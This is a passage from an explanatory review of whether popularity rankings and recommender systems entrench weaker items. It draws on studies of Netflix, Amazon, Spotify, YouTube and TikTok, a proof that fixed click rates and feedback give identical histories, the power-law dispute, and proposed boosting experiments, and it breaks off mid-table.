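A's lead can last only if this is more than one half. Subtracting 2/5 from both sides leaves $\tfrac{6}{35}f > \tfrac{1}{10}$, so $f$ must be above 7/12, or about 58 percent.

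If half of clicks come through the list, A gets 48.6 percent of all clicks even when it ranks first. A ten-click lead then disappears after about 350 clicks on average, and once B ranks first, it gets 67.5 percent. If 80 percent of clicks come through the list, A gets 53.7 percent when it ranks first and can stay ahead permanently. But B still has about a 23 percent chance of catching up from ten clicks behind, compared with 6 percent when every click comes through the list.

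The threshold depends heavily on how much the items differ in appeal. The table keeps the assumption that first place gets twice as much attention as second.

| A's share of self-directed clicks | Share of clicks that must come through the list for A's lead to last |
|---|---|
| 35% | 89% |
| 40% | 58% |
| 45% | 29% |
| 48% | 12% |

Self-directed attention therefore rescues a clearly better item much more readily than a slightly better one.

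This calculation assumes that the software ranks by total clicks and counts a click from a search the same as a click on the list. If it counted only clicks on the list, A would keep first place however many people searched for B. The calculation also assumes that self-directed clicks split 40 to 60 regardless of earlier recommendations or current popularity, that the fraction $f$ stays constant, and that only two items compete and neither ages.

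Users can also help a better item succeed by comparing items before they choose. Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, modelled users who each look at $K$ items and take the best. An item's chance of being among the $K$ falls with its popularity rank $r$ as $r^{-\alpha}$. If popularity doesn't influence what users look at, comparing two items is enough for the best item overall to become the most popular in the long run. With a mild popularity bias ($\alpha$ up to 1), users may have to compare a great many items. With a stronger bias, a small $K$ is enough again, but the best item takes more and more of the market.

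Gaeta and colleagues then added users who take whatever is most popular. If there are enough of these users, the best item cannot reach the top, however carefully everyone else chooses. In the simplest case, there are two items, A starts ahead, and the careful users all pick B. A keeps its lead if more than half of all users pick whichever item is ahead.

### Narrow searches and differing tastes

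Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006), in *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, expected that ranking pages by popularity would make popular pages even more popular. If people found pages only by following links, traffic to a page should rise in proportion to the number of links pointing to it. Search engines ranked heavily linked pages higher, and users clicked mostly on the top results. From these two relationships, they calculated that traffic from searches should rise as the number of links to the power of about 1.8. If new links followed traffic, this would create faster-than-proportional feedback, the kind that lets one item attract all the traffic.

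In their data on 28,164 websites, however, traffic rose more slowly than in proportion to links. They attribute this to people typing different queries, since the engine ranks only the pages that match each one. If everyone used a single ranking of a million pages, almost nobody would reach the page with the 10,000th most links. But a query that matches one page in 10,000 returns about 100 pages. If that page is among them, on average only one of the others has more links, so it appears near the top. (This assumes that a page's topic is unrelated to its popularity.) When Fortunato and colleagues simulated 4.5 million queries with realistic numbers of matching pages, they reproduced the traffic pattern closely.

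The traffic figures included every kind of visit, so they don't isolate the effect of search engines. *Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure* (2018) later found that sites scoring low on a link-based measure of importance got less traffic than their scores would predict, while the highest-scoring sites got the vast majority of traffic. The egalitarian result may therefore not hold in general. The mechanism behind it, narrow searches, still limits the analogy with preferential attachment because it replaces one big contest with many small ones, each with its own leader.

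Differences in taste have a similar effect. According to *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020), people who adopt Spotify listen to a wider range of music, which by itself makes any two of them more likely to have music in common. When this is adjusted for, their listening becomes less alike, especially among heavy users.

When tastes differ, a popularity list misses some of what people would choose, as a randomised experiment on Spotify shows. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 subscribers who had never streamed a podcast. For two weeks in 2019, each had a row of ten suggestions near the top of the app's home page. One group got the most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country. The other group got suggestions based on the music they played, and streamed 28.9 percent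 more podcasts. Each person in that second group listened to a narrower range of podcast categories, but people in the group differed more from one another in what they listened to.

### How much use recommendations cause

Platforms that publish traffic figures usually report how much use comes through recommendations. Aridor and colleagues note that Netflix puts this share at about 80 percent of viewing hours. *EmoTrack* (2026) repeats a circulating figure of 70 percent of watch time for YouTube, but that figure deserves little weight because it has no method behind it. On Amazon in 2013 and 2014, about 30 percent of visits to product pages came from recommendations. The share was just under 30 percent for books and more than half for shoes and clothes.

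If recommendations caused all the clicks they received, comparing these figures with the 58 percent threshold would suggest that a worse item could stay ahead on Netflix but not in Amazon's bookshop. Some users may have found the items anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015), the source of the Amazon figures, gives the example of someone shopping for winter gloves who clicks on a recommended hat. That person may have already wanted a hat and would have searched for one.

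To find out how common this is, Sharma and colleagues looked for products whose direct traffic suddenly jumped. When an author appears on television, for example, many people visit the page for the author's new book, and some click on recommendations for the author's older books. But the appearance may have made them want those books too. The researchers therefore kept only cases in which direct traffic to the recommended products stayed nearly constant, so any extra clicks on those products should come from the recommendation. They found over 4,000 such cases in the browsing records of 2.1 million people.

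About 3 in every 100 extra visitors clicked on a recommendation. At that rate, recommendations could have caused at most a quarter of the clicks they ordinarily received. If the same held for all of Amazon's recommendations, they would have caused about 8 percent of traffic rather than 30 percent. That is a big assumption, because the study covered only the non-personalised "Customers who bought this also bought" lists, and the products in it were mostly popular, with e-books over-represented.

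Netflix's figure shrinks in a similar way. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) fits a model of viewing choices to data on two million American subscribers and about 7,000 titles. It estimates that replacing the recommendations with random titles would cut engagement by 16 percent, and replacing them with a popularity ranking by 12 percent. Viewers would still search for titles and continue series they had started.

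They also compared an average viewer who has not been shown a title with a viewer whom Netflix has singled out for it. The second viewer is much more likely to play it. In the model, 51.3 percent of the gap comes from that viewer's existing interest, 41.9 percent from the recommendation working better on such people, and 6.8 percent from exposure that would affect anyone. Exposure alone still triples the average viewer's chance of playing a title. If these averages applied to one title that the average viewer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of playing, showing it would raise that chance to 3 in 1,000. A viewer whom Netflix had singled out would have about a 16-in-1,000 chance without the recommendation and 30 in 1,000 with it. By this rough calculation, about half of such plays would have happened anyway.

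The model assumes that what each viewer saw was random after accounting for the information Netflix used to choose it. This assumption is hard to verify, but the model's predictions about which titles viewers substitute for others matched a separate randomised experiment fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers had financial ties to Netflix. Their results, like those for Amazon, concern total use, so they can't show whether recommendations keep weaker titles ahead of stronger ones.

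### What people choose and what recommenders show them

Other researchers have compared the kinds of items people reach by each route. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) did this with bots in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. For each of 125 real people, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's viewing history, so that YouTube would have the same history for all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed recommendations instead: one took the first video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the home page.

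The researchers mainly measured how partisan the videos were. Bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real viewers had watched, and the difference was largest for people who watched a lot of far-right content. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a popularity score based on views, likes and comments, they found no consistent effect in either direction. This counts against the idea that YouTube strongly steers people towards videos more popular than those they would watch anyway.

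The study is weaker evidence about entrenchment. The researchers chose the 125 viewers for their political habits, and the histories covered only desktop computers. YouTube had probably recommended some of the videos in those histories, so the first bot did not represent a viewer uninfluenced by recommendations. A tilt towards popular videos too slight to detect in one person's viewing could still add up over millions of viewers.

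In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) sorted the July 2019 listening of over 100 million people into user-driven and algorithm-driven. They counted searches, personal collections and playlists made by other users as user-driven, and radio, personalised playlists and curated playlists as algorithm-driven. For the great majority of people, the user-driven songs were more varied. People whose listening had become more varied since July 2018 also tended to have shifted away from algorithmic sources.

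The researchers measured how similar a person's songs were to one another, which concerns neither politics nor popularity. Someone who plays only the biggest hits of ten different genres would score as varied. They also did not establish what caused the difference, since people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same. *Follow the guides* (2021) separates algorithmic recommendations from editors' choices and finds that, depending on the type of user, one can increase the variety of a person's listening while the other reduces it.

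More recent audits have mostly measured topics. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) made copies of TikTok accounts with identical histories and had each copy behave differently. They first searched for a topic, such as cooking or sports betting, watched 25 of the results and then kept watching that topic in the feed, which brought more of it. Skipping these videos reduced their number, and marking them "Not Interested" usually reduced it further. But when accounts resumed watching the topic, it often dominated the feed again. A search on TikTok can therefore change what a person sees long afterwards, and self-directed attention may help a neglected item most by changing later recommendations.

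*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared stated interests, recommendations and clicks for 1,583 user profiles on a news app. Recommendations and clicks differed in variety, partly because there were 95,143 recommended items and only 17,512 clicks, and a larger set tends to look more varied. The difference shrank but remained when the numbers were equal. Data on what a platform showed people is therefore a poor substitute for data on what they read.

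*Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms for YouTube* (2025), an audit that did measure popularity, followed chains of recommendations from video to video. View counts varied more at each step, and some videos four steps into a chain had over a billion views. The audit had no comparison with viewers who chose for themselves, so it can't show that the recommender favoured popular videos more than its users did.

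### Outside shocks and short lifetimes

A single burst of outside attention can permanently end an item's lead. Suppose that in the two-item list, every ordinary click comes through the ranking and A leads by 500 clicks. If a newspaper then sends 501 readers to B, B takes first place and draws three-quarters of clicks from then on.

The same burst could just as well lift A above B. If more than 58 percent of ordinary clicks come through the list, A would then keep its lead. Below that threshold, the steady flow of self-directed visits would make A's lead fade but preserve one given to B. Shocks alone only replace one lucky leader with another, unless outside attention tends to favour better items.

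Such shocks are common enough to matter. Over nine months, the surges that Sharma and colleagues found on Amazon brought visitors directly to thousands of products. The surges seldom spread to other products, and most led to no clicks on the recommendations beside the product. Kauffman, at Singapore Management University, examined ten months of listening by 557,554 users of a music social network. He found that outside information, such as news coverage, did more to spread songs than influence within the network did. Radio may even favour less popular artists. *Follow the guides* compares popular French stations with streaming histories from the same period. The stations repeated songs more, but often played more music by less popular artists.

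Titles that were once popular also leave the catalogue. So many titles join and leave Netflix that Aridor and colleagues could not classify titles during their 60-day experiment by their share of viewing before it. In models with ageing, this kind of turnover allowed newer items to overtake much older ones.

But a short lifetime can also stop a correction before it is complete. In the earlier case, half of clicks come through the list and A starts ten clicks ahead. If the two items receive 100 clicks a day between them, B needs about three and a half days to catch up. If both are posts that leave the feed after three days, A will on average have led for its whole life, even though self-directed attention was steadily reducing its lead.

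Turnover among posts doesn't guarantee turnover among their creators, either. Subscriptions, which users choose themselves, outlast individual posts. This is why well-connected creators kept their advantage in the simulation by Morini and colleagues, even though posts soon expired. The advantage was greater when the network had grown by preferential attachment, which gave a few accounts very many followers.

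### Recommendations behind self-directed visits

Defenders of the entrenchment argument can reply that attention that seems self-directed can result from earlier recommendations. Someone who searches for a singer may have first heard that singer in a recommended playlist, and someone who opens a channel they subscribe to may have found it in a feed. Anderson and colleagues would count a song in a listener's own collection as user-driven even if Spotify had suggested it the year before.

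Holtz and colleagues have the best evidence for this. Their experiment changed only the ten suggestions on the home page. Streams that started on the home page rose by 56 percent, but streams that started elsewhere in the app, such as in search or a listener's library, rose by about 10 percent too. Roughly a fifth of the extra listening came from these other parts of the app. In a traffic log, those extra streams would look self-directed, but they would not have happened without the better recommendations.

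The experiment's design probably explains part of this. The row of suggestions disappeared once a person had streamed or followed any podcast, so anyone who wanted the next episode had to reach it another way. The extra streams may come from people returning to a podcast they had found, without any deeper change in their tastes, but a traffic log would count them the same either way.

Music playlists have a similar lasting effect. BusinessThink's *How playlists shape music streaming revenue and demand* reports that adding a song to a playlist raised its streams by 8.5 percent on average, and that streams were still about 4 percent higher after the song was removed. More than half of the boost disappeared with the exposure, but the rest remained because people had made the song part of their regular listening.

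Platforms can also shape a search by choosing its words. TikTok displays ready-made queries that users can't switch off, and tapping one opens a search page. *TikTok Search Recommendations* (2025) collected 167 of these queries from the comment sections of 110 videos.

A small amount of such influence could change the outcome in the two-item example. When half of clicks come through the list, A's lead should fade. But suppose some self-directed clicks come from people returning to what the list once showed them, and these clicks split 4 to 3 in favour of A, as clicks on the list do. If they make up more than one-sixth of self-directed clicks, the list influences more than 7/12 of all clicks and A stays ahead.

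The list's share of clicks can also overstate its influence. People who already know what they want may click on the list only because it is the nearest link, and their clicks would split 40 to 60 even with A on top. If three-quarters of the list's clicks were of this kind, as on Amazon, a list that carried 80 percent of all clicks would have only as much influence as one that carried 20 percent with no such clicks. A breakdown of traffic by source therefore doesn't show how much of the traffic each source caused.

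The Amazon and Netflix studies give good reason to think that people would have made many recommended choices anyway, but the podcast experiment shows just as clearly that recommendations cause visits that look self-directed. Nobody in this dispute has measured how self-directed visitors divide between an early leader and a better rival. The 2/5 in the calculation represents that division, and the whole calculation depends on it.

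### Word of mouth

Users can also create cumulative advantage without any ranking, because a song with more listeners has more people to share it. In *Link Me Baby One More Time*, Babul, Hristova and colleagues (2024) studied this sharing on Spotify by tracking links sent between users and checking whether the recipient took up the artist. Platforms may log a visit from such a link as self-directed, even though the visit depends on the song's existing audience.

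Arvidsson, Hedström and Keuschnigg (2025), in *Wide Social Influence and the Emergence of the Unexpected*, argue that when social influence widens people's tastes, the music that becomes popular across a whole population can stop reflecting what its members first liked. They estimated how Spotify users affected one another by matching similar people, then simulated the effects on a larger scale. Matching can't fully rule out that friends shared a taste the researchers had not measured, and the large-scale result comes from the simulation.

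Word of mouth doesn't necessarily entrench a worse song, but it can make a better one take much longer to overtake it. Suppose song A has 60 percent of listeners so far and song B has the rest, but 60 percent of people who decide for themselves choose B. If everyone decided alone, A would lose its majority once the total number of choices had doubled. If 80 percent of newcomers instead copied a randomly chosen earlier listener, the total would have to grow 32-fold.

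Word of mouth combined with a ranking can protect A's lead permanently. Suppose 40 percent of clicks come through the list, 40 percent come from people who copy a randomly chosen earlier user, and 20 percent come from people who decide for themselves. Copying reproduces the items' existing shares, so it pushes neither item ahead. The outcome depends on the other 60 percent of clicks. Two-thirds of those come through the list, which is above the 7/12 threshold, so A can keep about 51 percent of all clicks indefinitely, even though most clicks don't come through the list.

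## What popularity records alone cannot show

Play counts and citation totals show how many people chose each item but not why. Even when past choices have no effect on later ones, these records can contain any of five patterns that people often cite as evidence of cumulative advantage: a few items far more popular than the rest, a Gini coefficient that rises over time, leaders that stay the same, a correlation between early and late popularity, and growth that speeds up as popularity rises.

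### Fixed click rates and feedback

Suppose every item on a site has a fixed click rate $\lambda$, which past clicks never change. The rates differ between items and follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, with parameters $a$ and $b$:

$$p(\lambda) = \frac{b^a}{\Gamma(a)}\,\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$$

The average rate is $a/b$ clicks a day. Each item's clicks arrive at random at its own rate (a Poisson process), so the chance of $k$ clicks by time $t$ is proportional to $\lambda^k e^{-\lambda t}$. An observer who sees the clicks but not the rates can multiply this by $p(\lambda)$, following Bayes' rule. The result is proportional to $\lambda^{a+k-1}e^{-(b+t)\lambda}$, which is another gamma distribution, with parameters $a+k$ and $b+t$. The observer should therefore expect a rate of

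$$\frac{a+k}{b+t}$$

With $a = b = 1$, an item that has nine clicks after four days should gain 10/5 = 2 clicks a day on average, and an item with none should gain 0.2. The popular item grows ten times as fast, but its earlier clicks caused none of this growth and are only evidence that its rate was probably high all along.

On a second hypothetical site, all items are alike and past clicks cause new ones. An item with $k$ clicks at time $t$ gets its next click at the rate $(a+k)/(b+t)$. This feedback site produces the same click histories as the fixed-rate site, with the same probabilities.

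To prove it, take an item whose clicks came at times $t_1, \dots, t_k$, with no others up to time $T$. On the fixed-rate site, an item with rate $\lambda$ produces this history with probability density $\lambda^k e^{-\lambda T}$. Averaging over the gamma distribution gives

$$\frac{b^a\; a(a+1)\cdots(a+k-1)}{(b+T)^{a+k}}$$

On the feedback site, the density is the product of the rates at the moments of the clicks and the chances of no click in between. The rate at the $i$-th click is $(a+i-1)/(b+t_i)$. The chance of no click between the $i$-th and the next is

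$$\left(\frac{b+t_i}{b+t_{i+1}}\right)^{a+i}$$

where $t_0 = 0$ and $t_{k+1} = T$. In the full product, each $b+t_i$ from the first click to the last appears $a+i$ times on top. It appears $a+i-1$ times underneath from the gap before the click and once more from the click's own rate, so it cancels. What remains is exactly the expression for the fixed-rate site.

The match includes the timing of every click, so no analysis of the click histories can tell the two sites apart, even with millions of items. The difference appears only when someone changes the click counts. If staff gave nine false clicks to an item that had none after four days, its expected growth would stay at 0.2 clicks a day on the fixed-rate site but rise to 2 on the feedback site.

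Statisticians met this problem a century ago in accident records. Workers who have had several accidents tend to have more, either because one accident makes another more likely or because some workers had riskier jobs from the start. Later writers called these explanations "true" and "apparent" contagion, respectively. *Multitype branching process with nonhomogeneous Poisson and generalized Polya immigration* (2019) mentions that the same process can be described as a contagion model for accidents or as a gamma mixture of Poisson distributions.

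The match is exact only if the rates follow a gamma distribution, but any spread of fixed rates makes popular items grow faster on average. Suppose the rates of items of the same age with $k$ clicks have mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. Items of that age with $k+1$ clicks then have a mean rate of $\mu + v/\mu$, which is higher than $\mu$ unless all the rates are equal.

### Correlations, stable leaders and rising inequality

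On both sites, with $a = b = 1$, the correlation across items between clicks in the first four days and clicks in the next four is 0.8. For two successive periods of $t$ days, the correlation is $t/(1+t)$, which reaches 0.98 when each period lasts 49 days. The size of such a correlation does not show what caused it, since the rank correlation in the simulation by Morini and colleagues was also 0.98, and there the ranking rule was the cause.

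Fixed differences in appeal also produce stable leaders, often faster than feedback does. Jiang and colleagues show that when two items differ in appeal, the chance of a late tie falls exponentially with the number of choices if people choose independently, but only as a power of that number under proportional feedback. If 60 percent of listeners choose song B regardless of what others did, the two songs tie again after the first 200 choices in only about 0.4 percent of runs. We would therefore expect the same song to be number one every week even if listeners didn't influence each other. A permanent leader among equally appealing songs would be better evidence of feedback, because without feedback such songs keep tying forever. But we can't tell from a chart whether the songs are equally appealing.

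Some items lead a popularity ranking simply because they are older. Mariani and Lü (2020), in *Network-based ranking in social systems*, give the example of the February 2016 paper that announced the first direct observation of gravitational waves. At the end of that year it ranked 12,482nd among papers in the American Physical Society's journals by PageRank, a score that rewards citations from papers that are themselves well cited. After an adjustment for age, it ranked 16th.

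The simplest preferential attachment models do make the testable prediction that the oldest items should be the most popular. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* describes an early dispute over this prediction. The websites with the most links were not necessarily the oldest, which counts against feedback among equally good sites but not among sites of differing quality.

The Gini coefficient can rise just because new items join with no plays, or because a platform's later users have more similar tastes than its first users did.

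Feedback also doesn't always raise the coefficient. On the feedback site with $a = b = 1$, the coefficient for total clicks is 0.67 after one day and 0.56 after four, and it keeps falling towards 0.5.

### The dispute over power laws

Proportional attachment in a growing network produces a power law, so researchers have often treated a power law as a sign of proportional attachment. In an exact power law, each doubling of the number of links reduces the number of items with that many links by the same factor. The usual alternative is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution also includes a few very popular items, and it is often hard to tell from a power law in real data.

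Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 928 sets of network data, mostly from biology, technology and social life. For each network, they chose the cut-off above which a power law fitted best, checked whether the fit was plausible, and compared it with four alternatives. A power law was plausible for 29 percent of the data sets. Only 4 percent met the strictest standard, which also required an exponent between 2 and 3 and a fit no worse than the alternatives. Another 49 percent showed no evidence of a power law. A log-normal fitted better than a power law in 48 percent of cases and worse in 12 percent, and the test couldn't distinguish between them in the rest.

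More than a quarter of the collection consisted of fungal and slime-mould networks, which grow through physical space and were unlikely to follow a power law. Excluding them raised the 4 percent figure to only 5 percent.

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, had objected to an earlier version of these results. They argued that real data never follow a pure power law, and that even preferential attachment doesn't produce one. When each newcomer makes one link, the Barabási–Albert model gives the fraction of items with $k$ links as

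$$\frac{4}{k(k+1)(k+2)}$$

Items with two links are four times rarer than items with one, and the factor for each doubling approaches eight only at high counts. Voitalov and colleagues therefore accepted any distribution that approaches a power law in its extreme tail, apart from slowly changing deviations. Forty-nine percent of the undirected networks they examined met their criteria. They acknowledge that no hypothesis test can work for so wide a class, because any finite set of data could also come from a distribution outside it.

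Another reply, *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019), compared networks with smaller samples of themselves and found that many changed with size as scale-free networks should. In *Rare and everywhere*, Holme (2019) traces the dispute to some researchers describing an ideal that a network would approach if it grew forever, while others describe the finite network they are studying. Holme adds that most colleagues had come to care more about whether a distribution has a heavy tail than about its exact form.

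The fitted exponents are also sensitive to fitting choices. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, refitted 3,440 distributions from Broido and Clauset's collection with a common automatic method. In 9.9 percent of them, the estimated variance could be finite or infinite depending on how items tied at the cut-off were treated. In a separate co-author network, the exponent rose from 3.0 to 6.0 when the method could choose from a wider range of cut-offs.

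Settling this dispute would not show what caused the distributions. Broido and Clauset describe the distribution of links as weak evidence about the mechanism behind it. *Scale-free Networks without Growth or Preferential Attachment* gave each item a fixed fitness and drew links between items according to the fitness of both. The resulting networks were scale-free, even though no new items arrived and having links did not help an item gain more. The paper calls this mechanism "good-get-richer". Likewise, if appeal follows a power law on a fixed-rate site, clicks will too.

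Feedback can also operate without producing a power law. *A Preferential Attachment Paradox* (2017) explains how preferential attachment in a growing network can lead to a log-normal distribution. The tail is even thinner on the feedback site with $a = b = 1$, where all items are the same age. After four days, the average item has four clicks, and only about 1 in 70,000 has 50 or more.

### Measured attachment rates

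*Preferential Attachment in Online Networks* (2013) points out that most studies inferred preferential attachment from a single snapshot, which can't show whether popular items grow faster. Records with dates allow a more direct test.

Jeong, Néda and Barabási, in *Measuring preferential attachment for evolving networks* (2003), recorded which of the items that existed at one date gained links over a short period afterwards. They kept the period short because every item's chance of a new link changes as the network grows. They estimated the exponent $\alpha$ in a rule under which an item with $k$ links gains new ones at a rate proportional to $k^\alpha$. Single years gave noisy results, so they summed the rates cumulatively, from the lowest link count to the highest, before fitting the curve.

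*Clustering and preferential attachment in growing networks* (Newman, 2001) studied scientists who write papers together. Newman built each network from five years of papers, then checked who gained new co-authors in the sixth. He gave each new link more weight when fewer scientists had the same number of past co-authors as the one who gained it. If that number made no difference, the weighted total would be the same for scientists with few past co-authors and those with many.

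| Network | Source | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to physics papers published in 1988 | Jeong and colleagues | 0.95 |
| Connections between internet networks | Jeong and colleagues | 1.05 |
| Film actors who appeared together | Jeong and colleagues | 0.81 |
| Co-authors in neuroscience | Jeong and colleagues | 0.79 |
| Co-authors in biomedicine | Newman | 1.04 |
| Co-authors in physics | Newman | 0.89 |

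Newman's figures cover only the range in which the rate was rising. The rate levelled off at about 150 co-authors in physics and 600 in biomedicine, presumably because people have limited time to collaborate.

These measurements show that well-connected items gained links faster, which rules out the possibility that all items are alike and new links fall on them at random. Fixed differences between items could still explain the faster growth. On the fixed-rate site with $a = b = 1$, growth is proportional to $k + 1$, so the same method would give an exponent close to 1 at high counts even though past clicks have no effect. The thresholds for permanent leads and monopolies in preferential attachment models apply only to exponents that measure a causal effect.

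Newman noticed this problem in a related result. Pairs of scientists who had often worked together were more likely to do so again, but pairs who publish a lot would show the same pattern without any feedback. Newman proposed comparing pairs with similar numbers of past papers but different publishing rates, but this wasn't possible with the data. The objection applies equally to the main result, since a prolific scientist has many past co-authors and will probably gain many new ones.

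Golosovsky (2018), in *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth*, simulated 400,000 items with fixed fitness and no feedback. Fitness followed a log-normal distribution, and all items lost attraction with age in the same way. Golosovsky then grouped the items by their number of links and measured each group's growth, as a researcher would with real data. Growth was proportional to the number of links plus a constant between 0.7 and 1. This rule is very close to the "citations plus one" that Price assumed for cumulative advantage.

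The reason is a formula that holds for any spread of fixed rates. Leaving ageing aside, if $N_k$ items have $k$ clicks after $t$ days, those items gain on average

$$\frac{k+1}{t}\cdot\frac{N_{k+1}}{N_k}$$

clicks a day. When rates vary widely, neighbouring high counts are about equally common, so the fraction on the right is close to 1 and growth is nearly proportional to $k+1$.

Golosovsky reports that larger sets of citation data have given exponents of about 1.25. Fixed rates can't sustain growth that steep, because the formula would then require $N_{k+1}/N_k$ to increase without limit, with more and more items at ever higher counts. Faster-than-proportional growth over a wide range is therefore some evidence of real feedback. But papers whose appeal rises at different times could also produce it, for instance when a neglected topic becomes fashionable.

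Over a narrow range of click counts, a click rate that rises faster than the count is weak evidence of cumulative advantage, even if each item's underlying rate never changes. Suppose half of all items average 0.5 clicks a day and half average 5. After one day, items with one click have an expected rate of 0.95 clicks a day, and items with two clicks have an expected rate of 2.9. The rate triples when the count doubles only because the second click makes it much more likely that an item belongs to the faster group.

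Golosovsky notes that papers of the same age differ far more in their citations than the basic preferential attachment model predicts, and that some gain citations faster as they get older. Feedback among equal papers can't easily explain this pattern. Fixed differences in fitness explain the wide spread. Feedback and fitness differences may well operate at once, in which case a measured exponent mixes the effect of past citations with differences between papers.

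### What further data can add

An exposure log records every time the platform showed an item, whether or not anyone clicked. Suppose one item has nine clicks from 90 impressions and another has none from five. At the first item's click rate of 10 percent, five impressions would bring half a click on average, so the second item's lack of clicks is little evidence of low appeal. If the second item had no clicks from 90 impressions, it would clearly be less appealing than the first, because the chance of that result at a 10 percent click rate is less than 1 in 10,000.

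This comparison assumes that similar people saw both items, or that the log contains everything the recommender used to decide who saw them. A personalised recommender shows each item to people who are likely to click on it, so an item it targets well can have a high click rate without much general appeal.

Outside researchers rarely have such logs. Morini and colleagues point out that audits usually lack the ranking rule and the list of items the platform could have shown but didn't. Their simulation provided both, so they could compare the Gini coefficient under each ranking rule with the coefficient under a newest-first feed. The difference between the two coefficients is more informative than either one alone.

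Recording each item's position makes it possible to correct for the extra attention that high positions bring. In the two-item list, correcting for the twofold advantage of first position shows that B is more appealing than A. But if that advantage were estimated as only 1.3-fold, B would seem slightly less appealing than A. The position effect therefore needs to be measured on lists whose order had nothing to do with appeal. The correction also assumes that the effect is the same for every item, which may be false if people scroll further for some kinds of item than for others.

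An outside measure of appeal, such as blind choices or expert judgements, lets researchers compare items that are equally good but had different early luck. The measure must be independent of popularity and reflect the tastes of the platform's users. Mariani and Lü describe tests that use experts' lists of important papers. They warn that if the experts chose mostly old papers, rankings biased towards old papers will look more accurate than they are. Experts may also know which papers are highly cited.

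Even an independent measure of appeal has to be very precise. Suppose experts score the items on the fixed-rate site, and among items with the same average score, click rates follow a gamma distribution with $a = b = 4$. The mean rate is still one click a day, but the variance is a quarter of what it was. After four days, an item with nine clicks should gain 1.6 a day and an item with none 0.5. The ratio has fallen from ten to about three, but the remaining gap comes entirely from differences in appeal that the scores missed. A researcher who assumed that the scores accounted for all differences in appeal would mistake this gap for feedback.

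Known changes to the ranking can reveal feedback without any measure of appeal. If all the feedback on the feedback site comes from a list ordered by popularity, and the platform switches to a random order after four days, the item with nine clicks and the item with none would gain clicks at the same rate from then on. On the fixed-rate site, the two items would keep gaining 2 and 0.2 clicks a day. If the gap in daily clicks persisted after the change on a real platform, that would count against the ranking as its cause, but visible counts or word of mouth could still be responsible.

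The comparison assumes that nothing else altered the items' growth at the same time. Platforms often release several changes together, and they may change a ranking because users' behaviour has already begun to shift. The evidence is much stronger if the ranking change left some items or users unaffected, because any shift that also appears among them must have another cause.

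## Experiments and audits that could detect entrenchment

When a platform changes its ranking for everyone at once, nobody can see what would have happened without the change. An experiment provides a comparison by randomly assigning which items or users get the change. To detect entrenchment, researchers must also find out which items people would prefer without the ranking, and run the experiment long enough to see whether an undeserved lead fades.

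### Measuring appeal independently

The simplest measure is a blind choice, in which researchers show the items to a random sample of the platform's users, in random order and without popularity counts, and record what they pick. The Music Lab experiment used this method for its independent group. The method works best before release, because people may recognise a famous song even when its play count is hidden.

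Blind samples need to be large. *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008) describes the public files from the four Music Lab experiments, which had 27,267 participants in total. In the first experiment, the 1,441 people in the independent group made 1,578 downloads, or about 33 per song. Chance alone would typically move such a count up or down by about 17 percent. Researchers would need about 3,500 blind choices between two songs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one is 10 percent more appealing than the other.

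Small samples can create false evidence of entrenchment. Suppose song B gets 110 of 200 blind choices, and researchers label song A weaker. If the songs were equally appealing, B would still do at least this well about 9 percent of the time. In that case, a lasting lead for A would look like entrenchment even though no better song had lost out. Researchers can reduce this risk by using half of the blind choices to select pairs of items and the other half to estimate the gaps between them.

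A recommender could also collect comparisons itself. Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, propose showing each user two creators, one after the other. Every possible pair appears in both orders, to equal numbers of users, so nobody gains from being shown first. In their model, users agree on who is better. Each user follows the first creator and then follows the second only if the second is better. With $n$ creators and $k$ users for each ordered pair, the $i$-th best creator ends up with

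$$k(2n - i - 1)$$

followers. Three creators and 100 users per ordered pair give 400, 300 and 200 followers, which matches the order of quality.

Real users don't always judge consistently, so Jaoua and colleagues calculate how many users it takes to give the better creator of a pair a 95 percent chance of coming out ahead. If each user judges correctly 90 percent of the time, each ordered pair needs 22 users, but at 60 percent it needs 1,480. A thousand creators would form 999,000 ordered pairs, so the method suits a small set of test items. Where tastes differ, there is no single quality ranking, and researchers would have to measure appeal separately for each audience.

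### Boosting items and then stopping

With blind scores in hand, a platform can give some items an undeserved head start and see how long it lasts:

1. Pair new items of the same kind and release date. In some pairs the two blind scores should be equal, and in others they should clearly differ.
2. Choose half of the pairs at random. In these, give one item extra exposure for a week, always choosing the weaker item if the scores differ.
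3. Withdraw the boost and let the ranking run as usual.
4. Compare the two items' daily plays in every pair, just after the boost and again months later.

Daily plays are a better measure than total plays because totals include the plays that the boost supplied. The pairs without a boost are needed because weaker items sometimes lead by luck. Suppose the weaker item leads in 30 percent of the unboosted pairs throughout, and in 80 percent of the boosted pairs just after the boost. If the 80 percent falls to about 30 percent within months, the platform has corrected the false leads. If it levels off at 60 percent, the boost has entrenched the weaker item in about 30 of every 100 boosted pairs.

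The equal pairs help to separate four possible results:

| Result | Boosted item just after the boost | Months later, against an equally appealing item | Months later, against a more appealing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | No gain in daily plays | Level | Behind |
| Temporary effect | Gains daily plays | Level | Behind |
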